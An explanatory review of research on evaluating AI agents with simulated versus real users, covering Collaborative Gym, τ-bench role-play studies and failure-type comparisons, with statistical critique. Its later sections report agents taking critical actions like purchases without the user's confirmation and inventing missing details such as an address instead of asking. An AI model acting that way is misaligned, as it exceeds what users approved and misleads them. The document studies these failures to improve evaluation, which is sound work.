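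Naous and colleagues also conclude that better assistants make worse simulators, but their figures support only the weaker claim that better assistants are not reliably better simulators. GPT-4o beat the smaller GPT-4o-mini on three of six measures and lost on the other three. Zhou, Sun and colleagues likewise found that, outside the GPT family, a model's general ability did not reliably predict how closely it resembled real users.

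*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) judges simulators by the assistants they help to train. In the study, 283 people compared these assistants with the untrained original. An assistant trained with a language model prompted to act as the user won 51% of comparisons, no better than chance, while one trained with a simulator that had learned from human messages won 58%. On a separate benchmark built from real conversations, adding personas made the prompted simulator more useful, but still less useful than the one that had learned from human messages. Using a larger prompted model did not help. The advantage of learning from human messages was clearest in creative writing and was not statistically significant in coding or maths.

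Training on human messages isn't a general solution either. On τ-bench tasks, UserLM scored 62.0 out of 100 for overall similarity to people, while the best prompted model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. UserLM was trained on general conversations and short summaries, so τ-bench's detailed instructions probably don't suit it.

### What simulation does well

A simulated customer can meet every agent with the same instructions, the same starting database and no memory of earlier sessions, though its wording may still vary. Yao and colleagues allowed this variation to measure reliability, while Barres and colleagues used a setting that makes the models' output as predictable as possible.

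Simulating users is also cheap. A τ²-bench session with GPT-4.1 as both agent and user cost about 14.5 cents. The 2,940 sessions needed to compare two agents five points apart would cost around $430, instead of $147,000 with human participants. This comparison somewhat overstates the savings, because the simulated sessions would repeat the same few hundred tasks and reveal less about other tasks.

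Perhaps the most useful advantage of simulation is that a researcher can change one thing about the user or the agent and keep everything else the same. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026), for example, starts with an AI that is high in warmth, expertise and three other traits, then lowers one trait at a time.

*ECom-Bench* (2025), a customer-support benchmark, varied the simulated user's mood, patience and clarity on 20 tasks. A GPT-4o agent succeeded 58.3% of the time with a calm, patient and clear customer. Its success rate fell to 55.0% when the customer was angry, 48.1% when they were impatient, 45.0% when they were vague, and 40.0% when they were all three. The researchers had picked tasks on which personas mattered, so the effects would probably be smaller on other tasks, and the effect of anger is less than one of the 20 tasks. The 13-point drop for vagueness is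 more interesting, and it would be hard to measure with real customers because researchers can't make them vague while keeping everything else about them the same.

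## Travel planning, writing and data analysis with simulated and real users

Collaborative Gym, which Shao and colleagues first posted in December 2024, ran the same three kinds of task with both simulated and real users. The tasks were planning a trip, writing the related-work section of a computer-science paper (the part that summarises earlier research), and analysing tables of data.

### A shared workspace without turns

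Collaborative Gym lets the agent and the user act at any time, whereas the customer-service benchmarks have the agent and the customer take turns. Both can see and edit a text document. The writing tasks add a shared library of papers, and the data tasks add a shared notebook that runs code. Other parts of the workspace are private. For example, when the agent searches for flights, the user doesn't see the results unless the agent puts them in the plan or mentions them.

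Besides taking task actions, the agent and the user can each send a message or wait for the other. A person can watch the screen, but a program needs a signal that something has happened. The framework therefore notifies the agent when a shared part of the workspace changes, when its own private part changes, when a message arrives, and when nothing has happened for a set time. The last notification addresses a problem that Yijia Shao, the study's first author, described in a June 2026 talk. In early experiments, the agent and the user sometimes each waited for the other, and no work got done.

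Shao and colleagues compared three agent designs. The autonomous agent works from the opening request and never contacts the user. The basic collaborative agent is the same program with two extra actions, messaging the user and waiting. In preliminary tests, models rarely chose either action and often ignored the user, so the third design adds a planning step before each action, in which the model must decide whether to work on the task, send a message or wait.

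### What the simulated user knows and can do

GPT-4o simulates the user. It receives the same kinds of notification as the agent, and each time it chooses one of five actions: answer a question, give feedback, work on the task itself, do nothing, or end the session. It chooses based on the task description, the current state of the workspace, the messages and actions so far, and the hidden information.

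The simulated user has different hidden information in each task. The 102 travel requests come from the harder part of an existing benchmark, and the simulated traveller knows constraints such as the budget. For the 110 data questions, the simulated user has background knowledge about the subject and the tables. For the 100 writing tasks, the researchers took topics from published papers and gave the simulated author between three and nine hints about the section, such as its subheadings, citations or style. The simulated author therefore knows what the finished section should look like before the agent starts writing, while real authors often work that out by reading a draft they dislike.

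*ACCORD* (2026) points out that preferences in these tasks stay fixed throughout the session. This newer benchmark simulates shoppers and travellers whose preferences can depend on what the agent shows them. A traveller might want checked luggage only after hearing about a fare that includes it, or accept a second choice on learning that the first is impossible. These two kinds of preference were the hardest for all five models tested, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied every preference in less than 30% of sessions. But the benchmark fixes the triggers and second choices in advance, so its results don't show how often real users change their minds like this.

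### Less work finished, but better work

Each agent could take up to 30 actions. A task counted as delivered if the shared document wasn't empty at the end, so even one line of an itinerary would pass. Shao and colleagues then scored the delivered work from 0 to 1. A program checked travel plans for common sense and for the user's constraints, GPT-4 graded the writing against a rubric, and an analysis scored 1 if its finding matched the known answer.

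Four models, two collaborative designs and three tasks give 24 comparisons between a collaborative agent and an autonomous one that uses the same model. The collaborative agent delivered work less often in 20 of them, and all four exceptions were in writing. The quality of delivered work was also higher in 20 of the 24, but only ten of these gains are marked as statistically significant.

These quality scores need some care, because they leave out undelivered work. A team that fails to deliver on the hardest tasks can raise its average without doing anything better. The study's combined score avoids this by counting undelivered work as zero, but Shao and colleagues report it only for the collaborative agents. Multiplying the autonomous agents' delivery rates by their quality scores gives the missing half of the comparison:

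| Combined score | Best autonomous agent | Best agent with a simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Related-work writing | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Data analysis | 0.43 | 0.39 |

The collaborative agent does better in only nine of the 24 comparisons, and in only one of the eight in data analysis. Someone who saw only the simulated results could reasonably conclude that a data-analysis agent does better without a user.

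The planning step helped the collaborative agents, raising the combined score in 10 of the 12 pairings of model and task. It also made GPT-4o check with the user far more often. In data analysis, for example, confirmation questions that got a reply rose from 0.15 to 1.53 per session. A similar step in *ACCORD*, which made the agent decide each time whether to ask or act, did not improve results for newer models. Those models could already draw out preferences that the user hadn't mentioned, so perhaps they gained little from a reminder to ask.

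### What real users thought of the results

In the real-user condition, 99 people took part in 150 sessions, 50 for each task. The researchers first recruited by word of mouth, then found travel planners on the freelancing site Upwork and data analysts on Prolific, a site for research participants. They paid participants $8 an hour. Everyone worked with the same agent, GPT-4o with the planning step.

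Some of these users revealed what they wanted very gradually. In one session, a traveller planning a week in London asked for business class with a lie-flat bed after the agent had run several searches. Once there was a draft, the traveller explained that the seven days had to include both flights. The traveller then asked about the British Museum, the Tower of London and flight times, and also made some searches and edits without the agent's help.

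Afterwards, participants rated the result and the collaboration, and compared the result with what an autonomous agent had produced from their opening request alone.

| | Travel planning | Related-work writing | Data analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered, simulated users | 73.5% | 97.0% | 89.1% |
| Delivered, real users | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Real users who preferred the joint result | 86% | 66% | 74% |
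| Real users' satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.78 | 3.06 | 4.06 |

The simulated rows here are for the same GPT-4o agent with the planning step.

As in simulation, joint work with real users seems to give better results when it gets finished, but it does not seem to go unfinished often. Real users clearly preferred the joint results in travel planning and data analysis. The preference is less certain in writing, where 33 of 50 people chose them, which is compatible with a true share of about 51% to 79%.

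These percentages measure the value of the whole collaboration, only part of which comes from the agent. The autonomous agent had no information about the lie-flat bed. People may also favour a plan they have spent an hour shaping, and some of the improvement may be their own work, as Shao acknowledged in the talk. The comparison is still the right one for someone deciding whether to stay involved or leave the agent to work alone.

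Real users were least satisfied with the writing task. In travel planning, they mostly made small changes to a decent first draft, and in data analysis they could ask new questions while the agent wrote the code. Writing required choosing and organising papers, which takes more expertise, so users often had to direct the agent step by step. The simulated results did not indicate that satisfaction would be lowest in writing. Writing had the highest delivery rate of the three tasks in simulation, and the automatic grader gave it nearly the same average score with simulated users (0.64) as with real ones (0.66).

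### Why real users finished

Shao attributed the difference in delivery to real people pushing the work towards completion even when the agent behaves badly, while a simulated user and an agent may each assume that the other should do the next part. A person can also type the missing text into the document.

The step limit explains little of the difference. With simulated users, the GPT-4o agent never reached its 30-action limit in travel planning, yet more than a quarter of those sessions ended with an empty document. In writing, it ran out of actions in 25% of sessions and still delivered 97% of the time. The empty travel sessions must have ended because both sides stalled or the simulated user closed the session too early, but Shao and colleagues don't report how many ended each way.

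Chance does not plausibly explain the difference in delivery rates for travel planning. If the true rate with real users had been 73.5%, the probability of 50 deliveries in 50 sessions would have been 0.735⁵⁰, or about one in five million. The same calculation gives about 0.3% for data analysis. It gives 22% for writing, so there is no good evidence of a difference in that task.

Still, 100% probably overstates how persistent people are. The participants were paid and gave their ratings at the end, so anyone who gave up halfway might be missing from the data. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, analysed 228 real-user sessions from the same three task environments, with agents based on GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash. Only 184 sessions (81%) produced a final result.

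One analysis of the real-user sessions includes 83 of the 112 travel sessions, 61 of the 69 data sessions and all 47 writing sessions. If it left out only the sessions without a result, the delivery rates were 74%, 88% and 100%, close to the 73.5%, 89.1% and 97.0% for simulated users. This may well be a coincidence. The three counts add up to 191 instead of 184, so the choice of sessions must have differed in some other way, and not all the agents were the same. But some of the sessions may have come from the public website that *Co-Gym* (2025), the project's software page, announced in February 2025. Visitors to a free website can leave whenever they like, so a simulator that often fails to finish might represent them better than it represents paid participants.

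### What else changed between the two conditions

Replacing the simulated user with a person was only one of several changes.

| | Simulated condition | Real condition |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Collected in advance, many of them chosen to be hard | Mostly the participants' own, it seems |
| Tools | Fixed databases of flights, hotels and papers | Live searches of the web, places and papers |
| Collaborative agents | Four models, two designs | GPT-4o with the planning step |
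| Main measure of quality | Automatic checks and a language model as grader | Participants' ratings |
| How the user sees the work | Text notifications | A web page with a chat and the shared workspace |

Each of these differences could affect the results. A live search can find a hotel that a fixed database lacks, and people may bring easier tasks than researchers select for a benchmark. The role-play study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues kept many more conditions the same, but nobody in it was planning a real trip.

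It isn't entirely clear how many people in Collaborative Gym were working on their own tasks. *Co-Gym* says that users provided the tasks in the real condition, but Shao said in the talk that people from Upwork did assigned tasks. Both descriptions may be accurate for different participants, in which case the real condition mixes personal tasks with something closer to role-play.

All the real users worked with the same collaborative agent, so the study can't show whether simulation ranks agents correctly. With simulated users, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest combined score among collaborative agents in travel planning, Llama 3.1 in writing and GPT-4o in data analysis, but the order might have been different with real users.

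Later work by the same group suggests that they could. *CollabSkill* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rated commercial agents using 386 working sessions with 93 people. Claude Code came first, although Codex leads on benchmarks of autonomous work. Shao also reported that members of the general public did significantly better with Anthropic's Cowork than with Claude Code, even though the two products share a model and the software around it. The main difference was the interface. Cowork doesn't require a command line and displays a checklist of what the agent has done. A simulated user that receives everything as text would probably miss most of this difference.

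### Did the simulated users pass for people?

In the first of two tests of their simulator, Shao and colleagues sampled 100 simulated sessions from each task and had three annotators judge each one. By majority vote, the simulated user responded appropriately to its goal and hidden information in 93.0% of sessions, was consistent in 92.0%, and behaved like a reasonable person in 90.3%.

These marks are good, but the researchers report no such ratings for real users to compare them with. Real users might even score lower. The London traveller, for example, corrected the length of the trip halfway through and wandered between questions, and could easily have lost a mark for consistency.

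In the second test, annotators saw two sessions on the same task, one with a simulated user and one with a human, and chose which was simulated or answered that they couldn't tell. Three annotators again judged each of the 50 pairs. They couldn't tell in 26% of the judgements. In the rest, they chose correctly 56.9% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing (p = 0.09).

Shao and colleagues take this as evidence that their simulator is realistic. The evidence is weak, because failing to detect a difference doesn't show that there isn't one. Only about 111 of the 150 judgements were actual choices, so a 95% confidence interval around 56.9% runs from roughly 48% to 66%. The data are therefore compatible both with guessing and with annotators who are right about two-thirds of the time. If their true accuracy were 60%, a test with 111 judgements would fail to distinguish it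 from guessing more than 40% of the time. The real uncertainty is larger, since three judgements of the same pair are not independent.

To show equivalence, researchers have to decide beforehand how large a difference they would tolerate, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. Suppose they would accept an accuracy between 45% and 55%. If annotators really were guessing, the number of independent judgements needed for an 80% chance of demonstrating this would be about

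n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 860

where 1.645 comes from a 5% risk of wrongly declaring equivalence, 1.28 from the 80% chance of success, 0.25 is the variance of a single guess, and 0.05 is the tolerated difference. That is nearly eight times as many judgements as the study had.

As a sensible control, the annotators also saw 50 pairs in which both users were human, but the researchers don't report how often annotators called those pairs indistinguishable. If that rate was also about 26%, the simulator did very well, but a rate of 60% would mean the annotators were noticing some difference between simulated and real users.

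In any case, two sessions can look alike to an annotator and still differ in ways that matter to a study. The measurements that Shao and colleagues took in both conditions are more informative about this. One of them is the balance of initiative. A language model labels each message according to whether it moves the work forward, for instance by proposing an action or asking a concrete question. If p is the agent's share of those messages, the balance is

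H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 when both sides contribute equally and 0 when one side makes all the moves. In the London session, the agent had 5 of the 11 messages with initiative, which gives 0.99. The labels agreed only moderately with those of human annotators, so small differences mean little.

| GPT-4o agent with the planning step | Travel, simulated | Travel, real | Writing, simulated | Writing, real | Data, simulated | Data, real |
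|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of initiative | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| Confirmation questions that got a reply, per session | 2.81 | 2.48 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 1.53 | 1.46 |
| Messages telling the agent to stop, per session | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.30 |

The confirmation questions match quite well between simulated and real users in all three tasks. But initiative in data analysis was much more one-sided with simulated users, and in writing, real users told the agent to stop about five times as often as simulated ones. This last difference is based on few messages, about 16 in 50 real sessions and 6 in 100 simulated ones, but it is consistent with the low satisfaction in the writing task.

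All these agents used models from 2024, so their success rates are out of date. The comparison between simulated and real users is still useful because it concerns what happens when an agent stalls or misunderstands and the user has to respond. But the size of the gap could easily change. An agent that never stalls would deliver a result with either kind of user, so the persistence of real people would no longer affect the delivery rate. It might instead show up in how much work they had to do.

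### What a good result costs the user

Imai and colleagues measured that work in their 184 finished sessions. They defined the cost of a session as the number of tokens the user wrote plus half the number the agent wrote, since reading is usually quicker than writing. (A token is a word or part of a word.) A language model graded the result from 1 to 5. The productivity of a session is then

P = z(Q) − z(C)

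where Q is quality, C is cost, and z converts each to the number of standard deviations above or below the average for that task.

Sessions that produced travel plans in the top quality group used between 854 and 60,324 tokens, about a 70-fold range. A benchmark that records only the quality of the plan would treat these sessions as equal. This matters especially in simulation, where a user can write any number of corrections without taking up a person's time. The 30-action limit in Collaborative Gym prevents very long sessions, but it doesn't distinguish between sessions that finish within the limit using few tokens and those that use many.

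The relationship between session length and quality varied by task. The rank correlation was 0.55 in writing, 0.27 in travel planning and −0.13 in data analysis. In a separate study, where 42 students worked with a GPT-5.1 chatbot to produce a chart from a large dataset, it was −0.48. More discussion probably helps an author decide what a section should cover, while a long session about a chart may mean that something keeps going wrong. A scoring rule that penalises every extra message would therefore underrate agents that help people write.

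*Completion ≠ Collaboration* uses simulated evaluations to examine how an agent's usefulness grows as the user gets more involved. In the talk, Shao described a study of this kind in which extra turns improved results with Claude models but not with some others. How much a longer session helps may therefore depend on both the task and the agent.

At equal quality, real users in more expensive sessions were less satisfied (a correlation of −0.24), but they rated the result itself about the same. A researcher who asked only about the finished plan would have missed the difference in satisfaction.

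The automatic grades are a bigger worry. Imai and colleagues checked them by grading 60 of the Collaborative Gym results themselves, and their scores correlated well with the model's, at 0.68. The users' own ratings correlated with the model's at only 0.14, which is not clearly different from zero with 155 sessions. One possible reason is that an outsider can check whether an itinerary names a restaurant for every meal, but only the traveller knows whether the trip is worth taking. Participants may also have rated generously or inconsistently. Either way, a model's grades can agree with researchers' grades and still be a poor guide to what users think, and much of the quality measured in simulation depends on grades like these.

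Imai and colleagues also conclude that agents should ask questions early, before a misunderstanding becomes hard to fix. In the most productive quarter of sessions, 44% of the agent's turns contained a probing question, compared with 27% in the least productive quarter. (An appendix gives 51% and 25%.) In the less productive sessions, users did more of the clarifying and repairing.

That advice is sensible, but the evidence for it partly results from how productivity was measured. Agents asked an average of 1.81 probing questions per session in both groups. The productive sessions were shorter, as they tend to be when the measure penalizes length, so the same number of questions made up a larger share of their turns. The pattern also appeared only in writing and travel planning, with almost no correlation in data analysis or the chart task. An experiment could settle the matter by giving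 two groups of real users the same agent and instructing it to ask questions early in only one group.

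## Which failures the simulated sessions under-reported

Shao and colleagues also compared how agents failed with simulated and real users. They read all the Collaborative Gym sessions with real users and listed 26 types of failure in five categories. Three of the researchers then marked which types occurred in each of 150 real sessions and 150 simulated ones.

| Category | What the agent does wrong | Real | Simulated |
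|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Doesn't give or ask for information that the work depends on | 65% | 80% |
| Situational awareness | Loses track of the task or the conversation | 40% | 47% |
| Planning | Doesn't make, update or carry out a coherent plan | 39% | 43% |
| Environment awareness | Misjudges what its tools and data allow | 28% | 13% |
| Personalisation | Doesn't adapt to the user | 16% | 11% |

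The rates of all 26 failure types add up to an average of 3.1 types per real session and 2.9 per simulated session. But the mixture differed, and all seven types in the last two categories were less common in simulation.

### What a correlation of 0.803 shows

Shao and colleagues summarise the comparison with a Spearman rank correlation. This ranks the types from most to least common in each condition and measures how well the two orders match. If d is the difference between a type's two ranks and n is the number of types, then, apart from a small correction for ties,

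ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A value of 1 means that the orders are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The correlation across the 26 types is 0.803, which the researchers call strong alignment. If the orders were unrelated, a correlation this strong would occur by chance less than once in a million times. Ruling out chance shows little, though, because two sets of sessions with similar agents and tasks were always likely to produce related orders.

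The correlation also ignores how large the rates are. The five categories are in the same order in both conditions, so the correlation is 1, even though environment failures were less than half as common in simulation. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives an example of the same problem, in which two raters' readings have a Spearman correlation of 0.94 although they differ systematically at both the low and the high end of the scale.

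Most of the agreement between simulated and real sessions across the 26 types comes from the most and least common failures. The four most common failures with real users were all among the five most common in simulation, and rare failures were mostly rare in both. For the twelve types that occurred in 10% to 18% of real sessions, the correlation calculated from the published rates is only about 0.05. Their real rates are so close together that a second batch of real sessions might well put them in a different order. Still, the study offers no evidence that simulation can rank moderately common failures, which include some of the most serious ones.

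### The largest gaps

| Failure | Real | Simulated | Real minus simulated, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't assess whether a request is feasible | 13% | 3% | 10 (4 to 16) |
| Takes a critical action without prior confirmation | 18% | 8% | 10 (2 to 18) |
| Misses an implicit cue to act | 12% | 5% | 7 (1 to 13) |
| Doesn't seek clarification of an unclear or incomplete request | 11% | 5% | 6 (0 to 12) |
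| Repeats questions because it neglects earlier messages | 13% | 26% | −13 (−22 to −4) |
| Doesn't announce or confirm actions beforehand | 29% | 46% | −17 (−28 to −6) |

The intervals are approximate because they come from rounded percentages and treat every session as independent. With 26 types to compare, one or two would probably show a gap by chance. This makes the evidence on clarification fairly weak, but the evidence on infeasible requests is much stronger.

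Repeated questions and unrecognised infeasible requests were equally common with real users, at 13% each. In simulation, repeated questions were almost nine times as common as unrecognised infeasible requests. A team that had only the simulated sessions would naturally fix repeated questions first.

The last row uses the definition from the paper's full list of failures (type C.2). Elsewhere, the paper attributes the same 46% to agents that ignore the user's messages. That is a different fault, because an agent can read every message and still start work without announcing what it will do.

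Simulation over-reported unannounced actions but under-reported critical actions without confirmation, possibly because less was at stake in the simulated sessions, so fewer actions counted as critical. The choice of agents may also have contributed. All the real users worked with an agent that had an extra planning step, which made it check with the user more often. If some of the 150 simulated sessions used agents without that step, they would contain more unannounced actions even with real users.

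For infeasible requests, the more likely explanation is that simulated users seldom made any. Their tasks came from collections prepared in advance, while real users could ask for whatever occurred to them. This could produce the observed gap even if the agent handled infeasible requests equally badly in both settings. To use invented figures, suppose the agent mishandles 60% of such requests, and 22% of real users and 5% of simulated ones make one. The failure would then appear in about 13% of real sessions and 3% of simulated ones.

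This kind of gap is fairly easy to close once someone knows about it. Shim and colleagues, for example, programmed their simulated customers to request things that the agent's tools couldn't do. Simulated users can also reveal when agents fail to ask for clarification, if the tasks call for it. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using agents, describes agents that noticed a problem with the task but invented the missing information instead of asking. Others asked so vaguely that the user couldn't help. Errors by the simulated user explain little of this, since only 4 of the 312 replies that the researchers checked were wrong.

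### Reproducing a known failure is easier than discovering it

Shao and colleagues drew up their list of failure types from the real sessions alone, so it would omit any failure that occurred only in simulation. The comparison can therefore show how well simulation reproduces failures that researchers already know about, but not whether they would have discovered those failures through simulation.

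The annotators found 24 of the 26 failure types in the simulated sessions, but they knew what to look for. Someone reading the same sessions without the list might not notice that an agent had agreed to something impossible, particularly if the simulated user didn't object. There would also be few examples to notice, since three per cent of 150 sessions is only four or five.

Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, also tested whether simulated sessions reproduce what happened in human ones, not whether they reveal new failures. One of their measures compares the type of failure in a human session with the type in its simulated counterpart, but only where the agent was at fault for a failure in both. They found that the simulators that most resembled people were not always the best at reproducing an agent's successes and failures, so a realistic simulated conversation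 won't necessarily show the failures that occur with real users.

A direct test of which failures simulation can discover would need two teams working independently, one listing the failures in simulated sessions and the other listing those in real sessions. The result would be the share of failures on the real-session list that the first team also found. Collaborative Gym has both kinds of session, but its published analysis does not include this test.

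### How many sessions it takes to see a failure

Even a perfect observer can't find a failure that doesn't occur in the sessions. If a failure affects a share p of sessions, the chance that it occurs at least once in n independent sessions is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

and the number of sessions needed to reach a given chance P is

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p)

The formula is well known in usability testing, where researchers find a product's faults by watching people use it. Lewis and Sauro explain in *Sample Sizes for Usability Studies* that the popular advice to test with five users came from eleven early studies in which the average problem affected 31% of participants. At that rate, five participants are enough to find about 85% of the problems.

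Failures on infeasible requests occurred in 13% of sessions with real users, so five such sessions have only a 50% chance of including one. A 95% chance takes 22 sessions (ln 0.05 / ln 0.87 = 21.5). At the simulated rate of 3%, it takes 99. For the same chance of seeing a critical action without confirmation, it takes 16 real sessions or 36 simulated ones, and for missing clarification it takes 26 or 59.

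Rare problems can also be serious. *Usability testing* (2010) describes an experiment by Spool and Schroeder in which 49 people tried to buy something from a website. The first five participants revealed only 35% of the problems, and some serious problems that prevented purchases did not appear until the 13th and 15th participants.

Using a single average rate for all failure types overestimates the share that has been found, as Vandewalle, Caron and colleagues (2020) point out in *Estimating the number of usability problems affecting medical devices*. Suppose half of an agent's failure types each occur in 20% of sessions and the other half in 1%. The average is 10.5%, and with that rate the formula predicts that 20 sessions will reveal 89% of the types. They will reveal only about 59%, because they catch nearly all the common types but only 18% of the rare ones. The average is also likely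 to be too high, since researchers can calculate it only from the failures they have already found.

### What zero sightings can rule out

Two types of failure never occurred in the simulated sessions. In 3% of real sessions, the agent couldn't work out the next step without explicit guidance, and in 2% it proposed actions it couldn't perform.

A failure that never appeared in 150 sessions could still have a true rate of up to about 2%, at 95% confidence. This limit comes from solving (1 − p)¹⁵⁰ = 0.05, and it is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of sessions. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same rule in drug safety, where regulators use it to set an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that didn't occur in a trial. The limit is higher for smaller groups. If only 50 of the 150 sessions had involved travel planning, a failure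 that never appeared in those 50 could have a rate of up to about 6% there.

So simulation may occasionally produce both of these failures. The comparison with real users is also inconclusive, because 3% and 2% of 150 sessions are at most five and three sessions, respectively. Differences that small between two groups could easily be due to chance.

### When cheap sessions make up for a lower rate

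For a rare failure, a 95% chance of one sighting takes roughly 3/p sessions. If each session costs c, finding the failure costs about 3c/p. Simulation is therefore the cheaper way to find it when

c_real / c_sim > p_real / p_sim

For infeasible requests, the ratio on the right is about 4.3. An hour-long session with a participant paid $50 costs more than 300 times as much as a 14.5-cent simulated session, so simulation seems much more cost-effective.

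But somebody has to read the sessions. If a researcher who earns $50 an hour spends ten minutes on each one, that adds $8.33 per session and brings the total to about $840 for the 99 simulated sessions and $1,280 for the 22 real ones. If the participants earned $8 an hour, as they did in Collaborative Gym, the real sessions would cost only about $360, less than the simulated ones. A language model could do the reading and restore most of simulation's cost advantage, provided it could detect the failure.

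Running more simulated sessions also helps only if they put the agent in new situations where it could fail. A thousand runs of a feasible task won't produce an infeasible request unless the simulated user sometimes departs from the task.

### What people reported about commercial agents

Two studies of commercial agents show how people experience such failures. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people use one of two agents that can control a web browser, OpenAI's Operator or Manus. Each participant did two of three assigned tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal development. Participants chose the destination or topic, so the tasks were more personal than scripted ones, but nobody had to pay for the holiday.

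The researchers chose easy tasks, and most people completed them, but the agents often made wrong assumptions about their users. One participant got a slide deck about bats that consisted mostly of pictures, as if the speaker were already an expert. Another received travel tips for someone who had never flown or been abroad. A third complained that the agent hadn't asked whether they wanted one bed or two.

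That last complaint was also about trust. Shome and colleagues found that agents assumed users' trust before earning it, by rushing into personal decisions or needing access to accounts. Some participants didn't want to hand over their Google login, and one said they would plan a trip themselves first and then compare the agent's version with their own.

Participants also had trouble recovering from errors. Fourteen of the 31 encountered at least one operational error, such as a website that blocked the agent as a suspected bot. Operator often froze without an error message, and some people didn't realise anything had gone wrong. Others blamed their own computer's security settings. When Operator asked one participant to take over the browser and sign in to a slide-making site, the participant thought they were supposed to make the slides themselves.

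Nevertheless, people liked the agents. On a standard usability questionnaire scored out of 100, Operator averaged 88.8 for holiday planning and Manus 78.0. None of the participants had used an agent before, so novelty may have raised the scores. A researcher who collected only ratings would have missed many of the problems.

In *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 221 Reddit posts and interviewed 14 users to study people's own use of agents that click and type in graphical interfaces. One agent that should have selected flights on the 19th and 26th chose the 18th and 27th. Another ordered two items without notifying the user, and a third stopped a long screen recording, which lost all the footage. When a user hadn't given an address, an agent might enter the word "example". Agents also got stuck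 in loops, repeatedly opening and closing a settings menu to look for an option they couldn't find.

Several of these incidents match the failures that simulation under-reported in Collaborative Gym. The unannounced purchase is a critical action taken without confirmation, and the made-up address is a failure to seek clarification. But neither study can confirm the size of the gaps. Shome and colleagues count how many people met a problem only for operational errors. Zhang and colleagues searched Reddit for words such as "mistake" and "fault" and kept only posts about things going wrong, some of which describe fears rather than events.

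### Which of these failures a simulated user could show

A program can detect an unannounced purchase with little need for a realistic user, by checking a test shop's records to see whether the agent placed an order before getting approval. It can catch wrong flight dates just as easily if the task includes the right ones.

Wrong assumptions are harder to reproduce in simulation. A simulated user can object to the bat slides if its brief says it knows little about bats, but then the designer has to anticipate the assumption. Real people have many such facts about themselves and often don't know which ones matter. One participant in Shome and colleagues' study said, "it doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it". A simulated user with a list of preferences in its prompt has already been told which facts matter.

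Simulation can test only part of the problem with trust. A designer can instruct the simulated user to refuse to share a password and see whether the agent finds another way to do the job. But the simulated user has no account to lose, so its responses are poor evidence of how many real users would refuse, or would agree when they shouldn't.

During recovery, both the agent and the user can make mistakes. Testing the agent on a website that blocks it would show whether it recognises the problem, reports it and stops trying the same thing. Collaborative Gym's simulated sessions offered few such tests because they used fixed databases instead of live websites. The user's mistakes depend much more on what is on the screen. A simulated user that gets a text notification after a period of inactivity won't stare at a frozen browser and wonder whether its own computer is at fault. Zhou, Sun and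 colleagues also found that simulated customers tend to keep cooperating when an agent makes errors. A real person who doesn't understand what has gone wrong may make it worse.

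## Customer-service tests with people in place of the simulator

Collaborative Gym changed the tasks, the tools and the measures of quality along with the user, so it can't isolate the effect of the user. Two studies of τ-bench come much closer to isolating it. Both kept the benchmark's tasks and automatic scoring, used one agent throughout, and replaced the language model that plays the customer with people.

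### An index of resemblance

The larger study, by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, had 451 participants, all living in the United States. They chatted with an agent based on GPT-5.2, ended the session when they thought they were done, and filled in a survey. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, for a total of 495 sessions. The researchers then ran 31 simulators on the same tasks with the same agent.

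GPT-5 graded how well each participant had played the role and answered the survey, and the researchers kept only the sessions that passed. In a trial on 51 sessions, it rejected 15, including 6 that one of the researchers would have accepted. Some such filter is reasonable in role-play, but it removes people who ignored part of their instructions. Since customers' lapses are one reason agents fail, the filter probably raised the agent's success rate with people.

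To summarise how closely a simulator resembles people, Zhou, Sun and colleagues average six scores from 0 to 100 into a User-Sim Index. Four scores cover behaviour, one compares the agent's success rates, and one compares ratings of the sessions. The behavioural scores use the Sørensen–Dice coefficient. If a simulator does something at rate M and people do it at rate H, the score is

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

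People were polite in 15.3% of their turns and GPT-4o in 49.0%, so GPT-4o scores about 48 for politeness, where 100 means equal rates. When a behaviour is rare, even a small difference can lower the score a lot. If people ask for clarification in 0.8% of turns and a simulator never does, the simulator scores 0.

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the models, 76.0, while one group of people compared with another scored 92.7. The index is a plain average, so the 16.7-point gap can be traced to the scores being averaged.

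| Component | People compared with people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Contribution to the gap (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 7.1 |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 | 1.9 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 2.3 |
| Reaction to error | 93.5 | 87.6 | 1.0 |
| Success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 | 0.6 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 3.9 |

More than two-fifths of the gap comes from communication style, which includes short messages, thank-yous and dashes. The agent's success rates contribute less than a point. The success-rate component is therefore a better guide than the index to how often an agent will succeed with customers.

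### Polite, forthcoming and quick to forgive

One task is to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the participant typed only those, and when it asked which order included the purifier, the participant wasn't sure. The session took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number. It later thanked the agent and confirmed the item, order and refund method in a single message. Its session took three turns.

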